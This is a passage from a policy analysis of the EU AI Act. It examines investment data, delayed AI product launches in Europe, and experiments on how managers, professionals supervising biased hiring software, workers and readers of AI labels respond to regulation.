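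Most of this gap exists because Europe has less venture capital overall. If European investors had put 34% of their money into AI, as American investors did, their AI investment would have totalled €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. This supports Bradford's view that shallow capital markets hold Europe back more than regulation does. The rest of the gap comes from AI's lower share of European investment, which could partly reflect fear of the Act. But that share had risen to 27% by 2025, when the proposal had been public for four years.

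A few very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). IT infrastructure appears to have received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but its share falls to 28% when only the EU's 27 member states are counted. Funding in those states has not risen above its 2021 level. That was a record year for venture capital almost everywhere, so the Act, which was proposed the same year, may not be the cause.

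Data in the same paper incidentally show how much depends on the date a researcher picks. The median of an AI hiring index across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and strongly positive in the next two years. Anyone using it to judge the AI Act would see a slump after the Act was proposed in 2021 and a boom after it entered into force in 2024.

EU investors supply 26% of the money in European AI deals above €25 million, and American and British funds supply most of the rest. Foreign investors have evidently not abandoned European AI, but these figures cannot show whether they would have invested more without the Act.

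### Products that came late

The largest companies announce when they keep a product out of Europe, but companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a patent or a start-up. Critics of EU regulation cite the withheld products more often than any statistics.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Delay | Law the company named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 (US) | March 2025, text only | 18 months | GDPR |
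| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | September 2026 | No date | Nearly 12 weeks so far | Digital Markets Act |
| Google's Gemini Spark, now Tasks | July 2026 (over 160 countries) | No date | At least 4 months so far | None |
| Google's Personal Intelligence in cars | October 2026 | No date | Over 6 weeks so far | None known |

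None of the companies is known to have named the AI Act as the reason for these delays.

Meta postponed its chatbot in June 2024 after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. The dispute concerned the GDPR. In July 2024, Meta also said it would withhold future models that handle images and sound as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was again more concerned about data protection than the AI Act, which had not yet entered into force.

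Apple has twice blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for delays in launching products in the EU. This competition law requires the largest technology companies to give rival services the same access to their devices as they give their own. The first delay set many Europeans back by less than five months. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to EU iPhones also introduced the German, French, Italian and Spanish versions worldwide, so Germans who wanted it in their own language waited no longer than German speakers elsewhere.

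The second delay may last longer. Apple gave no timeline, as Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published on 8 June, Apple said that regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one proposal was an intermediary layer between rival assistants and the phone, and another was to introduce the feature over 18 months. Apple released the new software on 14 September (Apple, 2026).

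Siri AI comes close to a natural experiment, because Apple decided to offer it in the EU on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to both Macs and iPhones, but the DMA's duties cover only Apple's phone and tablet software, not its Mac software. In the EU, Apple is withholding the assistant only where the DMA applies, which is strong evidence that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR is stopping it. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that users in China also face a delay.

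Google's reasons for withholding Gemini Spark from Europe are harder to establish. The feature can use a person's browser, saved passwords and accounts for tasks such as starting a flight booking. Constantin reports that when Google expanded it in July 2026, the company left out the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and gave no reason. On 3 December Google opened the feature, by then called Tasks, to 184 more markets, but again not to Europe. Simons (2026) suggests in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that privacy rules are the cause, and quotes a Google manager who hopes Europe will come next.

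The list of excluded countries supports that suggestion. Neither the AI Act nor the DMA is law in Switzerland or the UK, but both countries have data protection laws similar to the GDPR. Google may also treat western Europe as a single region for convenience.

Personal Intelligence adapts Google's assistant to what the company knows about a user. Maldonado (2026), in *La IA de Gemini llega a los coches con Personal Intelligence*, reports that Google launched it in Android Auto, its system for cars, on 20 October, but not in the European Economic Area. The GDPR and the DMA restrict how Google may combine personal data from its services, so either could be the reason for the exclusion.

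### Delay as a bargaining tactic

A company that wants a rule changed can gain by withholding a popular product and blaming the rule. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* that critics see Apple's announcement as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU.

The Commission disputes Apple's account. BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apple had asked for an exemption from the duty to open its system to rivals, failed to get one and then decided not to launch. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes the Commission as saying that Apple was "simply unable" to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) points to a Commission Q&A page that also contradicts Apple's account. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold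 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's Tim Cook and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen held a video call three weeks after the announcement.

Apple and the Commission each have an interest in blaming the other, and both accounts could be partly true. Giving a rival's assistant access to messages and apps creates real security problems, and they also give a company good reason to ask for an exemption. How a delay ends is better evidence of its cause. If the Commission gives way and the product appears soon afterwards, pressure probably worked. In the first delay, however, Apple evidently found a way to launch without a change in the law. In March 2025 the Commission set out in detail how Apple had to open its system to other companies' devices, and Apple Intelligence arrived in the EU less than two weeks later.

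Google may have a commercial motive for delaying the feature in Europe. Constantin notes that the company was weeks away from having to let rival assistants on Android match its own, so a European launch could have helped competitors. Google also loses little revenue by waiting, because European subscribers pay the same price without the feature. Its silence does not fit a public pressure campaign, because no one has told users which law to blame.

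As critics predicted, suppliers have withheld consumer assistants from Europe, but mainly because of competition and data protection law. Loosening the AI Act would not bring Siri AI to European iPhones. These cases also come from a few very large companies whose launches always make the news. An American start-up that sells software for screening job applicants could skip Europe because of the high-risk duties without anyone outside the company hearing of it. To find such cases, researchers would have to record now which hiring products are on sale in Europe and the United States, and check again after December 2027.

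## Experiments on the safeguards and on managers

Researchers can run experiments before the high-risk duties apply. They can describe a rule to one group of managers, or give one group of recruiters a biased tool to supervise, and compare them with a similar group. If the researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. The weakness is that participants usually know they are in a study and lose little by choosing badly.

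### What managers plan when they read about regulation

The main experiment on AI rules and firms took place in the United States in August 2019, 20 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 managers at firms with at least 50 employees in healthcare, transport and retail. All the managers read that many companies already used AI. A fifth then read a paragraph about bias, safety and transparency that did not mention the law, and the rest read about one of four kinds of regulation. They all then gave the number of business processes, from none to ten or more, in which they would adopt AI in the following year. The average was 3.4.

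| What the managers read about | Change in planned AI processes |
|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how they use AI and what effects it has | −0.55, or about 16% |
| The approach of the agency that regulates their industry | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Existing liability, employment and civil rights law | Fall at least as large as for the bill |
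| California's new privacy law | Fall, significant only after all statistical adjustments |

Managers who read about existing law cut their plans as much as those who read about the bill, even though the existing laws already applied to their firms and so meant no new costs. Much of the 16% therefore probably reflects the thought of legal trouble, and little of it reflects an estimate of what compliance would cost.

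The results for small firms support the same conclusion. Plans fell mainly at firms with revenue below $10 million, but the bill was aimed at firms with at least $50 million or with data on more than a million consumers, so most of the small firms were reacting to a law that would not have covered them. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that regulation deters small firms most. It also suggests that telling those firms clearly which rules don't apply to them would be a cheap remedy. Similarly, far more firms in Germany complain of legal uncertainty than use AI in hiring.

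Managers who read about the bill also moved 3 percentage points of their AI budget into planning a strategy, mostly from staff training and software purchases. Strategy took about 15% of the budget on average. The size of the budget and plans for patents or new products did not change significantly. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, describes a trade-off between ethical concern and adoption. That summarizes the answers fairly, but they don't yet show a trade-off with productivity, because using AI in fewer processes lowers output only if the tools a firm gives up would have worked.

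The results by industry are less reliable. In retail, plans fell by 23% to 28% under all four texts, while in transport they did not fall significantly under any. The survey had more than 20 outcomes and four treatments, which makes nearly 90 comparisons even before splitting the sample, and four or five of those would look significant by chance alone.

The survey took about seven minutes, and nobody spent any money. It took place three years before ChatGPT, when most managers were deciding whether to try something new. Giving up a tool that staff already use every day would be a harder decision. Unlike the American bill, the AI Act attaches its heavy duties to listed uses, so a European manager who read an accurate description of it might cut plans for recruitment software and keep other AI plans unchanged.

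No published experiment appears to have tested how information about the AI Act affects European managers' plans. The newer experiments test the effects of information about the technology instead. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave randomly chosen German firms information about productivity gains from AI or about its use in their industry. The information made firms more optimistic. It also made them more likely to use AI a year later if the person who had answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. A short text in a survey can evidently affect what a firm does a year later, so it would be wrong to dismiss the American result just because stated plans aren't binding.

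*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes a similar experiment with employers in tax advice. Information about automation raised their plans to adopt AI by 13% but did not change how many posted job vacancies over the following months. The employers had not planned to change their hiring, so the vacancy result matches their stated plans.

### Professionals who supervise a biased tool

Both the GDPR and the AI Act rely on a person who can overrule the software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether that person prevents discrimination. The researchers, most of whom work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

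The experiment had three steps:

1. A group of 528 people from the general population played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained software on the results to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
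3. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair software's grades and a third saw the generic software's grades. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

The researchers warned the professionals who used the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
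|---|---|---|
| No software | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair software | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic software | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic software as readily as the fair one. The generic software turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, adds that oversight may perpetuate it.

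But the grades had little effect on the professionals' choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose software recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, so that on its own it would select 1,000 men. Reviewers who had no preference themselves and followed it 55% of the time would select 550. They would remove most of the software's bias, but also most of the effect of good advice, because they cannot tell biased advice from good advice.

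In the experiment, biased software made the professionals' choices worse for women than if they had never seen it. No group let the software decide alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether having a reviewer is better than full automation. The result is a problem for the GDPR, under which the main question is whether a person really decides. People who go against the software nearly half the time clearly do decide, so Article 22 would probably not protect the women they passed over.

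The experiment also gives some support to the claim that safeguards reduce productivity. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either version of the software every time. Because they didn't, the groups with software earned no more than the group without it. Human judgement therefore cancelled the gain from better predictions without making the choices reliably fairer. Removing gender and nationality also lowered the software's accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both losses are uncertain, however, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants for testing, so the software graded the same 528 people it had learned from. This probably made it look better than it would in real use.

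Gaudeul and colleagues also write that the professionals overrode the fair software partly to satisfy their own preferences. Their data support this only in a weak sense, because personal preferences influenced choices just as much in the group without software. The fair software therefore neither restrained those preferences nor gave people a new way to act on them.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted to know when they should override a recommendation, and they complained that nobody ever told them whether a decision had turned out well. The AI Act will require employers to give overseers training and authority. These answers suggest that the authority will achieve little unless the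 training covers when to use it and employees can use it safely.

For a law that relies on human reviewers, the result makes the steps before and after the review more important. The fair software removed the gender bias, so the provider's checks on data and design look more useful than a warning to the recruiter. Those checks aren't enough, because the bias in favour of Germans persisted when the software ignored nationality. Only a count of the candidates recruiters finally chose would reveal that bias. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions and reviewing the overrides. The AI Act requires employers to monitor how the system performs, but it contains no explicit duty to monitor the choices people make with it.

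The participants were real professionals, and 55% of them often used decision-support software at work, but the task was much less realistic. They chose between strangers based on six characteristics, one of which was income. Those in personnel earned an average of about €6 for the task, and those in banking about €4. No applicant could sue them, no manager would see the result, and they had no training of the kind the AI Act will require. In one respect the task was easier than actual recruitment, because they saw both applicants side by side. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 900 ranked applications never sees the people the software has rejected.

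Few other studies can confirm or correct the result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), researchers in Copenhagen who work with the job portal Jobindex, say that comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are scarce.

### Worker consultation in three German firms

Aloisi and De Stefano support their case for collective bargaining with an OECD experiment in three German firms. They report that consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from a new system.

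Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* used a simulation of an algorithmic management system with workers at three manufacturers. The researchers could alter the system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted on how to design it. Milanez reports that such talks can lead to a design that the participants "deem" to preserve the productivity gains and improve the work. This finding is based on their shared opinion of a simulation, and nobody measured output at a factory that had installed the system.

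The study is also very small, and Milanez asks for further research with more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate the findings. Three firms provide at most three independent tests of whether consultation produces a good compromise. If such talks succeeded only half the time, talks at all three firms would still succeed one time in eight.

The setting was probably favourable too, because firms that let outsiders run an experiment on consultation are likely to get on better with their works councils than firms that end up in court. A simulation is also easy to change. An employer that has already bought a finished product may be able to switch off a few functions but not redesign it, which supports Aloisi and De Stefano's argument that workers' representatives need to be involved early. The experiment also does not address employers' main complaint, which is delay. A laboratory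 session cannot reproduce a dispute like the one over MetLife's tools, which lasted 13 months before a French court suspended them.

Still, the study is evidence against the strongest version of the productivity argument, that every improvement for workers must reduce the firm's output. At least some people with opposing interests thought they had found a design that helped workers without reducing output. The study does not estimate how often that happens.

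Other research adds little. The OECD's surveys, summarised in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, find that workers do better where employers consult them, but this may be because considerate employers both consult their staff and treat them well. In an experiment by Strobel (2025), people's performance fell under an automated process no matter who had decided to automate it. If the same holds in workplaces, consulting workers will protect output only where it changes the tool.

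### Labels and lost trust

Article 50 of the AI Act rests on the assumption that people are better off knowing when a machine produced what they see. In experiments, the most consistent effect of telling them is that they trust the content less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not participants had already suspected it. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful, novel and meaningful when the label named AI as the creator.

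Because the paintings were identical, their quality cannot explain the lower ratings. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which readers found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy, even though they rated the same articles as accurate and fair. Readers can also come to distrust the outlet that publishes them. One explanation is that readers take the label to mean AI wrote the whole article without human supervision.

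Those readers would often be right under Article 50. Text that has been reviewed and has a responsible editor is exempt from labelling, so a label will usually mean that the text lacks a review or a responsible editor. If readers penalise labelled text, publishers have a reason to pay for a proper review, but also to claim the exemption after a cursory one. An authority would struggle to prove that a review was cursory.

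A label also affects how people judge the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on warnings attached to disputed claims. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those claims, but when only some items carried a warning, people found the others more credible, even after researchers had explained how they assigned the warnings. The paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

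Under Article 50, the internet will continue to mix labelled and unlabelled generated content, because advertisers who obey the law will label their videos and fraudsters will not. If the research on warnings carries over to deepfakes, the labels on other videos will make a fraudster's unlabelled video seem slightly more genuine. Tools that detect generated content could offset this effect, but only if the fraudster's software marks its output and the mark survives.

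Lower trust can be good or bad, depending on the content. A viewer who learns that a video of a politician is a deepfake ought to stop believing it. But if an accurate weather report loses readers because it is labelled as drafted by software, the label has done some harm and little good. Most of these experiments measured trust or liking. A better test of Article 50 would measure whether labels lead people to believe fewer false things.

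Laboratory participants also look at a label because the researcher has put it in front of them. On a phone, many people will scroll past it, which would weaken both its useful and its harmful effects. A label's wording, position and appearance change how people understand it, so results for one design may not hold for another.

### Do guarantees make people use AI more?

The AI Act's defenders argue that rules create trust in AI, which leads people to use it. The experiments on labels do not refute this, because a label only tells people that AI is involved, while a right to an explanation or a human review gives them some recourse if the AI goes wrong.

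People may want such guarantees but not use AI more when they have them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, covers AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. It randomly varies the features of possible rules to find out which ones people prefer. The results are useful to legislators, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the rules would lead anyone to use an AI system.

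Two planned experiments come closer. *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, a trial due to run until May 2027, will test whether reassuring information and transparent policies on AI use lead workers to use AI more. A company policy is weaker than a law, but it's what most employees would read. In *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) plan to tell managers how many workers in their sector accept AI and see whether the managers then expect to adopt more of it. This would test the second half of the defenders' argument, at least for trust among employees.

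The existing evidence is discouraging for the argument that rules encourage the use of AI by building trust. Information about rules made American managers care more about safety and plan to use less AI. The oversight experiment also included a small test of this argument, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. They told one group of professionals that relying on the fair software would ensure that they did not discriminate, and told another that the generic software might make them discriminate. The first group, which had the kind of assurance the AI Act is supposed to provide, relied on its software no more than the second. However, the professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair, so an employer who could lose a discrimination case might value the assurance more.
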